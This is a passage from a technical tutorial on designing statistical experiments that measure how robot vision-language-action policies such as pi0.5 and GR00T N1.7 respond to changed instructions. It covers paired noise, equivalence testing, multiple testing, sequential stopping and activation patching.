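So far all chunks came from one observation. To make a claim about the policy in general, we need many observations, and the instruction's effect will differ between them. For example, the bowl may be far from the cup in one observation and almost touching it in another.

Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true effect between observations and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of a single paired difference around the effect at its own observation. The experimenter takes $m$ independent observations and $k$ pairs at each. The average over the $k$ pairs has noise variance $\sigma_D^2/k$ on top of the variation $\tau^2$, and averaging over observations divides the sum by $m$:

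$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{mk}.$$

Only $m$ appears in the first term. With $\tau=1$ cm and $\sigma_D=2$ cm, the standard errors are as follows.

| Observations $m$ | Pairs per observation $k$ | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.37 cm |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 cm |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.32 cm |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.22 cm |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.12 cm |

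One pair from each of a hundred scenes gives a more precise average than ten thousand pairs from ten scenes. With ten scenes, the standard error cannot fall below $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ cm, however many pairs are sampled.

With ten scenes and a thousand draws at each, a permutation test that shuffles instruction labels within each observation can give very strong evidence that the instruction matters in at least one of those scenes, but it cannot show how large the average effect would be across a hundred new ones.

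The formula also assumes independent observations, which frames from one episode are not. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so their effects are almost the same. If the effects at any two frames of an episode have correlation $r$, then $L$ frames are worth

$$\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\,r}$$

independent observations. For 100 frames and $r=0.5$ this is about 2. An experimenter who took 100 frames from each of ten episodes and treated them as 1,000 separate observations would, when the variation between observations dominates, report a standard error about seven times too small. Averaging the effect over each episode and treating the episode as one observation avoids the mistake. Episodes that share a table layout need the same treatment, and so do instructions. A conclusion about object swaps in general cannot rest on cup and bowl alone, however many scenes contain them.

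Extra draws are still useful because they take little time once a scene exists. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of several policies on H200 GPUs. With a vision-language backbone of 2 billion parameters, encoding the images and instruction took 45 milliseconds and the four flow steps of the action head took 67. With a backbone of 552 billion parameters, the times were 141 and 72 milliseconds. If a program stores the encoding, each further chunk takes only the action head's time, which is roughly a third of the full response time for the large model and somewhat over half for the small one. Refining many noise tables in one batch usually reduces the time per chunk further.

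The best number of pairs follows from the cost $c_s$ of a scene and the cost $c_d$ of a pair. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$k=\frac{\sigma_D}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_d}}.$$

With the small model's timings and the values above, the best $k$ is about 2 if thousands of independent scenes are already on disk, because each new scene then adds only two encodings. It rises to about 42 if somebody needs a minute to rearrange the table for each scene.

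### Supporting a claim of no effect

A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the policy treats a paraphrase like the original instruction. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, as ten hands were too few to detect the change from 80% to 30%. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no difference as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature.

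An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some margin $\Delta$, but not that it is exactly zero. The usual method, two one-sided tests, tests two hypotheses: that the effect is $\Delta$ or more, and that it is $-\Delta$ or less. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the experimenter may claim equivalence. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ gives the same decision.

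The experimenter has to state the margin in advance and justify it. Tomek and colleagues give an example from muscle fatigue, where if an acidification of about 0.3 pH units could explain a certain loss of force, a margin of 0.1 would be small enough to rule that explanation out. For a robot, the reason might be mechanical, for instance that a gripper arriving 1 cm off centre still closes properly on the object.

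When the true shift is zero, 80% power at the 5% level takes

$$n=2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 2\times8.56\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

independent chunks per instruction. Lakens tabulates the results: 69 for a margin of $0.5\sigma$ and 429 for $0.2\sigma$, slightly more than for detecting shifts of those sizes. Pairing again multiplies the number by $1-\rho$.

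Take two experiments from the table above, both with an estimated mean difference of 0.1 cm and a margin of 0.5 cm. With 100 scenes and 10 pairs per scene, the 90% interval runs from about $-0.1$ to $0.3$ cm, so the experimenter can claim equivalence. With 10 scenes and 100 pairs per scene, it runs from about $-0.5$ to $0.7$ cm, and the experiment is inconclusive. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. A shift can also be real and highly significant but well inside the margin, particularly with shared noise, which can make the estimate precise enough to detect a tenth of a millimetre.

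Claiming that two whole distributions are equivalent requires a margin on the distance between them. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, start from the hypothesis that the MMD is at least $\theta$ and look for evidence that it is smaller. One version of their test uses a normal approximation, which can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin or the sample is small. Their bootstrap version, which resamples the data to find its threshold, controls this error better but has less power. The experimenter has to work out what change in behaviour $\theta$ corresponds to. For the two-position hand with a bandwidth of 10 cm, tolerating a change of ten percentage points in the share of left-going hands means setting $\theta$ to 0.13.

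With shared noise, a simpler method is to average the size of the paired differences. The expected size, $\mathbb{E}\lVert D(\varepsilon)\rVert$, is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Because it is an ordinary mean, the standard error of its estimate falls as $1/\sqrt n$, even for a chunk with 350 entries. If the sample average is 0.30 cm with a standard error of 0.05 cm, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.38 cm, so we can be 95% confident that the instruction effect at that observation is below 0.38 cm. A high limit would be inconclusive, because the effect could still be small.

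Rare switches between modes can make this limit unreliable. If 1% of draws send the hand to the other side of the table, a sample of 100 pairs contains no such draw 37% of the time, and its standard error then does not reflect the switches. The experimenter should count switches separately. Even if none occur in 300 pairs, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 1%.

### Many instructions and early stopping

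An experiment with 20 counterfactual instructions requires 20 tests. If none of the instructions had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.0025 to count as significant. Keeping 80% power on each test at this stricter level raises the factor in the formula from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting a shift of $0.5\sigma$ takes 120 independent chunks per instruction instead of 63.

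Holm's method gives the same protection with at least as much power. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/20$, the next with $0.05/19$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The tests here depend on each other because every comparison uses the same chunks from the original instruction, but both methods remain valid under such dependence. For a first screening of hundreds of instructions, the Benjamini–Hochberg method may be enough, as it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects.

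Permutation tests also need enough shuffles to reach the stricter threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, each test needs at least 399 shuffles, and 9,999 is comfortably enough.

We can claim that all 20 paraphrases leave the movement unchanged only if all 20 equivalence tests succeed, so each test can use the ordinary 5% level without correction for multiple testing. However, the power to support this claim can be low. If each test succeeds 80% of the time and the tests are independent, all 20 succeed about 1% of the time.

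Stopping early creates another kind of multiplicity. An experimenter who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false alarm rate of about 14%. Snyder and colleagues designed their procedure, N-SCORE, so that the evaluator may check after every trial. Each trial yields one score between 0 and 1 for each of the two policies, $r_0$ and $r_1$, and the procedure tests whether the second policy has the higher mean. It updates a running total that starts at 1:

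$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left(1+\xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right).$$

The factor $\xi_{n-1}$ lies between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier trials, and acts like a gambler's stake on the next difference. The evaluator stops and declares a difference if the total reaches 20. If the second policy is no better, the bet is at best fair, so the total does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. In tests on more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, Snyder and colleagues report savings of up to 70% over methods with a fixed number of trials.

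The same rule can compare one policy under two instructions, with a score such as 1 when the hand goes left and 0 otherwise. If the hand goes left 30% of the time under one instruction and 80% under the other, with independent noise and a constant stake of 0.5, the total reaches 20 after roughly 17 pairs on average. The two runs in a pair can share noise, because the argument needs only the mean of the difference, but each pair needs a new draw. The rule tests one direction, so to test both, the experimenter runs a second total with the instructions swapped and stops when either total reaches 40. Early stopping saves little time for predicted chunks, which take a fraction of a second. It matters most for rollouts on a physical robot, where Snyder and colleagues put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60.

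### A pilot study and a complete design

The values of $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ in the formulas can only be estimated by sampling the policy. A pilot of a few hundred chunks gives estimates with some uncertainty. If 20 pairs show a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96 under a normal approximation. The required number of pairs is proportional to $1-\rho$, so it differs by a factor of six between the ends of this interval, and a careful experimenter plans for the lower correlation. To estimate $\tau^2$, the experimenter subtracts the estimate of $\sigma_D^2/k$ from the variance of the scene averages.

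For distances there is no simple formula, and simulation has to replace it. Reddi and colleagues describe the basic recipe: draw two samples from distributions that really differ, run the test, repeat many times and count the rejections. With real chunks it becomes:

1. Generate a pool of several hundred chunks under the original instruction at each pilot scene.
2. Draw two batches of the planned size from the pool without overlap, and give one of them the smallest effect that matters. For a shift, add it to the relevant commands. For a change of destination, replace the required share of chunks with ones that reach for the other object.
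3. Run the complete test, including scaling, bandwidth choice and shuffles, and record whether it rejects.
4. Repeat a thousand times. The share of rejections is the power. Without the added effect it should be no more than about 5%.

Planning for the effect size seen in the pilot would be risky, because a small pilot can easily overestimate it. The tests take little computing time. Stone's program compared two sets of 2,048 images, each image with 784 pixels, in about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

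Suppose an experimenter wants to know how a policy responds when "pick up the cup on the left" is replaced by a paraphrase, a version with a different object, a version with the direction reversed, or an empty string. The outcome is the hand's sideways position at the last executed row, measured in each scene towards the cup that the original instruction names. Without this convention, shifts from scenes with the cup on opposite sides of the other object would cancel. The smallest shift that matters is 1 cm. Suppose also that a pilot of 20 scenes with 20 pairs each suggests cautious estimates of $\tau=2$ cm and $\sigma_D=3$ cm.

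With 20 pairs per scene, the variance contributed by one scene is $4+9/20=4.45$ cm². Running four planned tests, each at a level of $0.05/4=0.0125$, raises the factor from 7.85 to 11.15. Detecting a 1 cm shift then takes $11.15\times4.45\approx50$ scenes, or 53 with the $t$ correction. The equivalence test for the paraphrase, at the same level and with a margin of 1 cm, takes about 58 scenes, so the experimenter settles on 60.

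| Part of the design | Number |
|---|---|
| Scenes, each from a different episode and layout | 60 |
| Instructions per scene (original and four changes) | 5 |
| Noise tables per scene, shared by all five instructions | 20 |
| Different noise tables in total | 1,200 |
| Encodings of images and instruction | 300 |
| Action chunks | 6,000 |
| Time with the 2-billion-parameter timings above | about 7 minutes |

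For each changed instruction, the program averages the 20 paired differences in every scene and treats the 60 averages as the data. The expected standard error is $\sqrt{4.45/60}=0.27$ cm. The program runs a two-sided test of the mean at the 0.0125 level for each of the object swap, the reversed direction and the empty string. The paraphrase counts as equivalent if its 97.5% interval lies within 1 cm of zero. At the expected standard error, this requires an estimate between about $-0.37$ and $0.37$ cm.

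The program also uses the same chunks to compare whole distributions. In each scene, it takes the original-instruction chunks from the first ten noise tables and the changed-instruction chunks from the other ten, and computes the energy distance between their endpoints. It averages this distance over the 60 scenes and computes a p-value from 9,999 shuffles within scenes. For a same-instruction baseline with equal batch sizes, it compares the two halves of the original-instruction chunks.

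## Experiments on how much the noise alone changes the actions

The worked design took its standard deviations from an imagined pilot study, but experiments on real policies give some idea of the true values. Researchers hold the images, the robot's state and the instruction fixed, draw new noise, and record how much the action chunk changes. An instruction's effect has to be detectable against this variation unless pairing cancels the variation.

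### One draw pushes many chunks the same way

Lee and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They generated chunks with $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 from 64 noise draws under each of 120 inputs, where an input is an observation together with its instruction. Let $y(\varepsilon,c)$ be the chunk for draw $\varepsilon$ and input $c$, and $\bar y(c)$ the average chunk over all draws. The directional bias of a draw is its average push over the $H$ rows of the chunk:

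$$b_c(\varepsilon)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[y_h(\varepsilon,c)-\bar y_h(c)\right].$$

This gives one number per command. Averaging the noise table over time gives a vector of the same shape, $\bar\varepsilon$, which is rarely zero because the table has only a few dozen rows at most. Lee and colleagues averaged each draw's bias over the 120 inputs and compared its direction with that of $\bar\varepsilon$. The cosine between them is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. $\pi_0$ had the highest value, 0.98, followed by $\pi_{0.5}$ with 0.96 and GR00T N1.7 with 0.87. An experimenter can therefore predict roughly which way a draw will push the arm before the model processes any image or text.

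Averaging over inputs raises these figures because differences between inputs cancel. At a single fixed input, the mean cosine was still between 0.88 and 0.96 in four combinations of model and dataset. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$ reversed the push almost exactly, with cosines between $-0.99$ and $-0.93$. Antithetic pairs should therefore work well on these policies for estimating signed averages.

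Two further quantities describe the size of the noise effect and its consistency:

$$\begin{aligned}
M&=\mathbb{E}_{c,\varepsilon}\,\lVert y(\varepsilon,c)-\bar y(c)\rVert^2,\\
C&=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\cos\left(b_c(\varepsilon),\,b_{c'}(\varepsilon)\right).
\end{aligned}$$

$M$ is the average squared distance between an action chunk and the average chunk over noise draws. $C$ is close to 1 when the same noise draw pushes the actions in the same direction under different inputs. For GR00T N1.7, $M$ was 5.59 and $C$ was 0.87 on Fractal, a dataset of robot demonstrations. On Bridge, another such dataset, $M$ was 3.30 and $C$ was 0.95.

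$M$ is a sum over all the entries in a chunk, so it is easier to interpret per entry. These chunks have 40 rows. If each row holds seven commands, six for the hand and one for the gripper, then an $M$ of 5.59 on Fractal means a standard deviation of about 0.14 per entry, and an $M$ of 3.30 on Bridge means about 0.11. These standard deviations are in the model's normalised units, so converting them to centimetres requires the scale of each command.

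### How far this supports pairing

These results support using shared noise, because a shift in the actions that the noise causes under both instructions cancels when they are compared. But $C$ is not the correlation $\rho$ that determines how many pairs an experiment needs.

One reason is that $C$ describes only the time-averaged push. In GR00T N1.7, this push accounts for 5% of the variation caused by noise on Fractal and 4% on Bridge. The rest is in how the movement unfolds within the chunk, which $C$ does not measure. If the rest were unrelated under two inputs, the correlation over the whole Fractal chunk would be about 0.04, and if it agreed perfectly, close to 1. A high $C$ is therefore much more encouraging for an experimenter who averages a command over the chunk than for one who reads a single row.

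The case for pairing is stronger for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, where the chunks have ten rows and the time-averaged push accounts for 77% of the variation. Lee and colleagues also found that the time average of the noise, which holds 10% of the noise energy, accounts for 62% of the noise-induced variance in the actions. If this component affects the actions equally strongly under two instructions and the remaining variation is unrelated, the correlation over the whole chunk would be about 0.6, and pairing would reduce the number of chunks needed by more than half. A pilot study is needed to check both assumptions for a given pair of instructions.

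The other reason is that the observation and the instruction changed together from one input to the next. Changing only the instruction is a smaller intervention, so the agreement might be higher, but it might be lower for draws whose actions go to a different object under the new instruction. Lee and colleagues do not report $C$ separately for two instructions at the same observation, which an instruction experiment would need.

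The consistency also depends on what the experimenter measures. Wang (2026), in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, studied the jerk when a robot finishes one chunk and starts the next. Across 16 fixed contexts with 24 draws each, the standard deviation of the difference in jerk between the boundary and the rows after it averaged 0.040 within a context and reached 0.097 in the most variable one. For comparison, failed runs on two LIBERO tasks exceeded successful ones by 0.110 and 0.238 on a similar measure taken over the whole run.

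According to *Noise-space steering III* (2026), a set of reading notes, Wang also tried the same 16 draws in 192 contexts. The notes attribute 59.1% of the variance in the boundary measure to the context, 1.4% to the draw and 39.4% to the combination of the two. These second-hand figures are compatible with a $C$ of 0.95. A push to the right reduces the jump between chunks if the previous chunk ended on the right, and increases it if the previous chunk ended on the left. A draw can therefore push in a consistent direction without having a consistent effect on jerk.

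### Narrow distributions with sharp boundaries

If the scene and the instruction almost determine the movement, the noise can change little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *Let It Be Simple* by generating action chunks in a single denoising step. An ideal first step moves toward the average chunk, so a single full-length step lands on that average, even when it lies between two good movements.

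One step nevertheless worked well on LIBERO. The table shows success rates for the released models over 500 episodes in each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Model and steps | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ten steps | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 94.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, one step | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| $\pi_0$, ten steps | 95.4% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 85.6% |
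| $\pi_0$, one step | 95.4% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 82.2% |

On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, one-step generation did as well as ten-step generation at inserting a battery (80% each), better at sealing a bottle cap (46.7% against 35%) and worse at the Tower of Hanoi (40% against 50%). One-step generation also lost its advantage when Chen and colleagues trained their own policies to predict 20 to 40 rows instead of ten. Actions can vary in more ways over a longer chunk, so results from short LIBERO chunks may not apply to policies that predict further ahead.

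These success rates show that the average chunk is usually good enough to complete the task, but the ten-step chunks may still vary widely around it if the task tolerates that variation. Saving time is also not a good enough reason to switch to one step, because the step count is part of the generator and changing it can change the action distribution. With an ideal one-step generator, the measured instruction effect would be only the difference between two means, and would miss any change in the spread or the number of modes.

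Chen and colleagues measured sensitivity more directly, using the largest singular value of the map from noise to actions. This value is the largest factor by which the map can amplify a very small change in the noise. It was mostly below 1 for the robot policies and two to three orders of magnitude higher for image generators. For the robot policies, the exceptions clustered around moments when the gripper opens or closes. At those moments, the researchers searched for noise draws with high sensitivity and changed them slightly in the most sensitive direction, which shifted the gripper's opening or closing by one or two rows of the action chunk.

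The factor can be low at most draws even when the distribution is wide. The policy that reaches for either the cup or the bowl has two destinations that are far apart, but a small change in the noise changes the destination only at the threshold, so the factor is zero almost everywhere. Sampling many independent draws would reveal both destinations, while a local measurement around a few draws could easily miss the threshold.

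The same work has the closest available result to changing only the instruction. Chen and colleagues removed the text from a small one-step policy's inputs. Success on the Goal tasks, which share one scene and differ only in the instruction, fell from 96.8% to 8.8%, but the distribution of sensitivities (how strongly the chunks respond to small changes in noise) was essentially unchanged. This is evidence that the noise level can stay similar across text conditions. It does not give an estimate of $\rho$, because the comparison does not test whether the same draw has the same effect under two instructions.

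### Experiments that choose or disturb the noise

Even a narrow distribution can contain differences that decide whether a task succeeds. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced fresh draws with one constant noise table for the entire task, without changing the network's weights. They ran the policy with many candidate tables, then tested the best one on starting states not used in the search. The best constant table beat fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks, in one simulated task by 79 percentage points.

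Patil and colleagues tried 300 constant noise tables in a simulated task where a robot must reach a finish line past three rows of obstacles. Different tables led the robot along different routes, including one that no demonstrator had taken. They also found that nearby noise tables can produce substantially different actions, which is consistent with the sharp boundaries that Chen and colleagues found between regions where the actions change little.

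Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise*, selected the noise anew at every step. Their method generates 12 action chunks from the current images and another 12 from the same images with the target object masked. It keeps the few normal chunks that are close to the other normal chunks and far from the chunks from the masked images, then executes the smoothest. They report improvements of 8–10% in simulation and 18.33% on a real robot. The first stage closely resembles an instruction experiment, except that it changes the image instead of the text. It uses distances within and between the two batches to find what the policy does differently when the information is missing.

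Smoothness may not be a good guide for every policy. *Noise-space steering III* tested it on ten draws per observation from a flow-matching policy. The smoothest draw was also the closest to the demonstration in 10.5% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. The test used recorded data, so it doesn't contradict the higher success rates in complete runs.

A separate team measured stability by disturbing each draw. In PICES, the method of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, the program adds a Gaussian table $\eta$, scaled by $s=0.25$, to the noise and generates a second chunk. The sensitivity of row $k$ is

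$$G_k=\frac{\lVert \tilde a_k-a_k\rVert^2}{s^2\lVert\eta\rVert^2},$$

where $a_k$ and $\tilde a_k$ are that row before and after the disturbance. The program does this for three draws and discards those whose first rows are more sensitive than the median. For each remaining chunk, it finds the first later row whose sensitivity exceeds the average of the first rows. It then picks the chunk in which this happens latest and executes the rows before that point.

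With GR00T N1.7 in simulation, PICES succeeded in 68.7% of episodes, compared with 68.5% when the robot executed one row at a time, and called the policy 60.3% less often. Always executing eight rows reduced success to 45.3%. On a real arm, PICES executed long stretches of rows while the arm carried a cube and shorter ones around the grasp and the placement. An experimenter should therefore estimate the noise level from several phases of a task, since frames from the approach alone could make the policy look steadier than it is.

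The same team compared predicted chunks with demonstrations at 1,000 observations. The first row of a single chunk had an average root-mean-square error of 0.190 per command in normalised units. Picking whichever of four chunks was closest to the demonstration reduced the error to 0.1795, even over eight rows. Prediction error includes the variation caused by noise, so the standard deviation of around 0.14 estimated above for the same model on Fractal is plausible. Noise would then account for a large part of the total error.

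### How the sampler changes the role of the starting noise

All the consistency measurements above come from deterministic samplers. Wang compared samplers on one trained Diffusion Policy network, so differences between them could not come from the weights. For each of eight fixed contexts, he tried 12 random directions in noise space and kept the one that changed the boundary jerk most. He then moved the starting noise step by step along that direction and correlated the distance moved with the boundary measurements.

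| Sampler, same weights | Correlation with boundary difference | Correlation with first jump |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDPM without fresh noise | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDIM | 0.961 | 0.927 |

The weak result for DDPM has a simple explanation in an idealised case. Take a single command whose demonstrated values have mean 0 and variance 1. When DDPM adds noise in training, step $k$ multiplies the current value by a factor $r_k$ just below 1 and adds enough noise to keep the variance at 1. The best estimate of the previous value is then again $r_k$ times the current one, so the generation rule becomes

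$$A^{k-1}=r_kA^k+\sigma_kz_k .$$

After all $K$ steps, only a fraction $r_1r_2\cdots r_K$ of the starting noise remains. The schedule makes this product almost zero so that the noising process used in training ends in nearly pure noise. Setting every $z_k$ to zero doesn't change the product, so the starting noise still has almost no influence. In this example, DDIM, followed exactly, instead returns the starting number unchanged.

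Wang also concludes that determinism alone is not enough and that the sampler must preserve the path from the starting noise to the action. But the row without fresh noise deserves some caution. Correlation does not depend on the size of the response, so in a smooth deterministic sampler even a tiny response should correlate strongly unless rounding errors hide it. The two DDPM rows also agree to three decimals, which would happen if the setting had no effect in the code. The contrast between ordinary DDPM and DDIM does not depend on the row without fresh noise.

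These correlations are between a push in the noise and jerk, not between two action chunks, so they are not values of $\rho$. But they suggest that sharing only the starting table would help very little under DDPM, since nearly all the variation comes from the later draws.

### What a fixed seed or zero noise leaves out

Fixing the seed or starting from all zeros makes a policy repeatable and doesn't necessarily make it worse. Lee and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$ with several kinds of starting noise on the same 2,000 LIBERO episodes.

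| Starting noise | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws | 93.8% |
| Draws scaled by 0.95 | 93.5% |
| All zeros | 95.7% |
| Time average removed | 96.7% |
| Time average removed, remaining noise scaled up to the original energy | 96.8% |

Scaling the noise by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 did not beat removing the time average. Zero noise had a higher success rate than ordinary draws here, but it isn't representative of them, because a noise table with ten rows of seven commands has a typical length of $\sqrt{70}\approx8.4$ and random draws practically never come close to zero.

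For a Gaussian policy, zero noise gives the mean chunk, so one pair of chunks gives the exact difference between the means. For a policy with two modes, zero noise can overstate or understate the change. In the earlier example, the hand goes left when the noise is below a threshold. If a new instruction reduces the share of draws that go left from 80% to 30%, the threshold moves from 0.84 to $-0.52$. With zero noise, the hand goes left under the first instruction and right under the second, which looks like a complete switch, although half of all draws go the same way as before. If the share falls only to 60%, the threshold moves to 0.25 and the hand goes left both times with zero noise, so the experimenter sees no effect, although a fifth of the draws have switched.

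A fixed random seed has the same weakness, and its result also depends on which seed the experimenter chose. The 300 constant tables of Patil and colleagues show this for routes around obstacles. In an extreme example for success, Wang restarted a simulated robot from one saved moment and changed only the noise for the next chunk, keeping the later noise matched. Success rose from 3.3% to 71.7%. This was the strongest case from a search that began with 223 candidates, so most moments are far less sensitive. But an experimenter who tests one seed at one moment can't tell how sensitive that moment is.

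If the robot will run with a constant noise table, that table defines the policy, and one action chunk per instruction gives the policy's complete response at a given observation. The experimenter must then use the same table in the measurement, because results from fresh noise describe a different policy.

Training a model to be less sensitive to noise also changes the measurements. Lee and colleagues added a training penalty for differences between the chunks predicted from $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, and removed the time average of the noise when running the model. On Fractal, $M$ fell from 5.59 to 1.53 and $C$ from 0.87 to 0.39. On Bridge, $M$ fell from 3.30 to 1.49 and $C$ from 0.95 to 0.21.

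If all commands became steadier by the same proportion, the Fractal standard deviation fell by a factor of 1.9. An instruction that still shifts the hand by the same number of centimetres would have an effect size, measured in units of noise, 1.9 times as large, and a test with independent draws would need fewer than a third as many chunks. A reader who saw only the effect size or the p-value might conclude that the model follows instructions better than before. Reporting the shift in physical units avoids this mistake.

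Because $C$ drops, an experimenter also cannot reuse the old model's $\rho$ to plan the new comparison. Lee and colleagues warn that their training may also remove useful variety when a task has several good solutions. If the original policy reached left or right under one instruction and the retrained one always reaches left, the retraining may have removed part of the instruction effect along with the noise.

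## Experiments that change the instruction and compare the predicted actions

An experimenter can feed a recorded observation to the policy with a different instruction and examine the predicted actions without moving a robot. One graphics processor can process thousands of recorded observations this way.

In a preprint of October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi compared the actions that $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 predicted under different instructions. They used versions of both models fine-tuned for LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The recorded data contain 378 episodes with about 101,000 steps. They drew 10,000 steps at random, left the two camera images and the robot's state unchanged, and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general terms, reversing directions, naming absent objects, and replacing the whole instruction with an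 empty string.

Some synonym swaps, such as "stove" to "kiln" or "drawer" to "cabinet", change the meaning of an instruction as well as its wording, so a policy that reacts to them may not be reacting to wording alone. Directions can be reversed only in instructions that contain a direction word, and Wulff and Cangelosi left the other samples out of that condition. The reversed-direction and empty-string results therefore cover different sets of tasks.

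### Copying activations between two runs

Wulff and Cangelosi tested where in the action expert the words take effect. Each layer adds its result to a running set of vectors called the residual stream. They intervened on this stream just after each layer's self-attention.

Activation patching needs three runs. The program runs the model with the original instruction and stores its activations, and does the same with the changed instruction. It then repeats the run with the changed instruction, but replaces the activation $a$ at one layer with the one stored from the original run. If $M$ is the model's prediction error, the effect of the layer is

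$$\mathrm{AcP} = M(\text{changed run with the original } a) - M(\text{changed run}).$$

A large positive or negative value means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the prediction. The drawback is that every layer needs its own extra run.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

$$\mathrm{AP} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{changed}})^{\top}\, \nabla_a M .$$

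The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the error changes as the activation moves away from its value in the changed run. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for all the layers. But each estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the two activations. If the error is flat near the changed activation and drops steeply further on, the gradient is almost zero and the method misses the drop.

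Attribution patching and activation patching agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of $r=0.946$ across the effects that Wulff and Cangelosi checked. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it was 0.097 without the reversed directions. The largest disagreements were for reversed directions in four layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, where attribution patching gave effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 and activation patching gave roughly $-0.05$ to $-0.35$. Attribution results for single layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ are therefore weak evidence unless activation patching confirms them.

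The sizes of the effects are easier to interpret than their signs. Under the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original activation reduced the error, as one would hope after "left" has been changed to "right". Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative effects in the last layers by suggesting that a corrupted instruction can bring the model closer to its target, but that would make the effect positive.

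### Findings by kind of instruction

Besides the causal effects, Wulff and Cangelosi measured how much the internal representation changed, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is higher when inputs with similar activations in one run also have similar activations in the other. The table gives the main results.

| Change | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or more general term | Weak effect, slightly stronger for verbs than for nouns | Weak effect, stronger for nouns than for verbs |
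| Reversed direction | Largest attribution effect, especially in layer 1; visible change in representation | Largest early effect, in layers 3, 5 and 7; little change in representation |
| Absent object | Weaker effect than changing the verb | About the same effect as a synonym |
| Empty string | Visible change in representation | Strongest effect in late layers; largest change in representation |

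The most surprising result is that, in GR00T N1.7, naming an object absent from the scene, such as a trombone, changed the predicted actions about as little as replacing "mug" with "cup". Wulff and Cangelosi had expected a large effect because the robot cannot carry out such an instruction. At the recorded steps, the noun had little influence on the prediction. This may partly reflect the benchmark, as its instructions are short and its layouts can reveal the task without them. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that their results may understate language sensitivity in scenes where the image is less informative.

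Measuring changes in a policy's representations is a poor substitute for measuring changes in its output. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the error but barely changed the representations as measured by CKA. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that "left" and "right" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so a small internal change can have a large effect on the action.

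They also conclude that GR00T N1.7 is the more sensitive model overall. This ranking is less certain than the pattern within GR00T N1.7 because it relies on the size of the attribution effects. These were systematically too small for most layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, and the error depends on how each model scales its actions.

### What the flow-matching loss measures

The error $M$ in these experiments is the flow-matching loss, the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the target $\varepsilon - A$. The chunk $A$ always comes from the original demonstration, even when the instruction describes something else.

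Let $e$ be the model's error under the original instruction, and $\delta$ the change in its velocity when the instruction changes. Then

$$M(\ell') - M(\ell) = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,e^{\top}\delta .$$

At a single step, the prediction can change without changing the loss. If the target is 0 and the predicted velocity goes from $0.1$ to $-0.1$, the squared error is $0.01$ both times. The change in loss is a better measure when averaged over many steps. An ideal network's error averages zero for any given input, so the second term averages to zero and the average rise in the loss equals the average squared change in velocity. A trained network has systematic errors, so this equality is only approximate.

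The program evaluates the network at noisy action chunks that already contain the demonstrated movement, and more of that movement can be recovered from the network's input when there is less noise. Because the program never generates a finished chunk, even a perfect estimate of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ would not be a distance between distributions of action chunks.

The policy that reaches for the cup ($-1$) or the bowl ($+1$) chooses the bowl 50% of the time when asked for the cup and 90% of the time when asked for the bowl. If the demonstration reaches for the bowl and the noise draw is zero, then $x_t = 1-t$. For this case, the table gives the ideal network's best guess of the finished action at three noise levels.

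| Noise level | Asked for the cup | Asked for the bowl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
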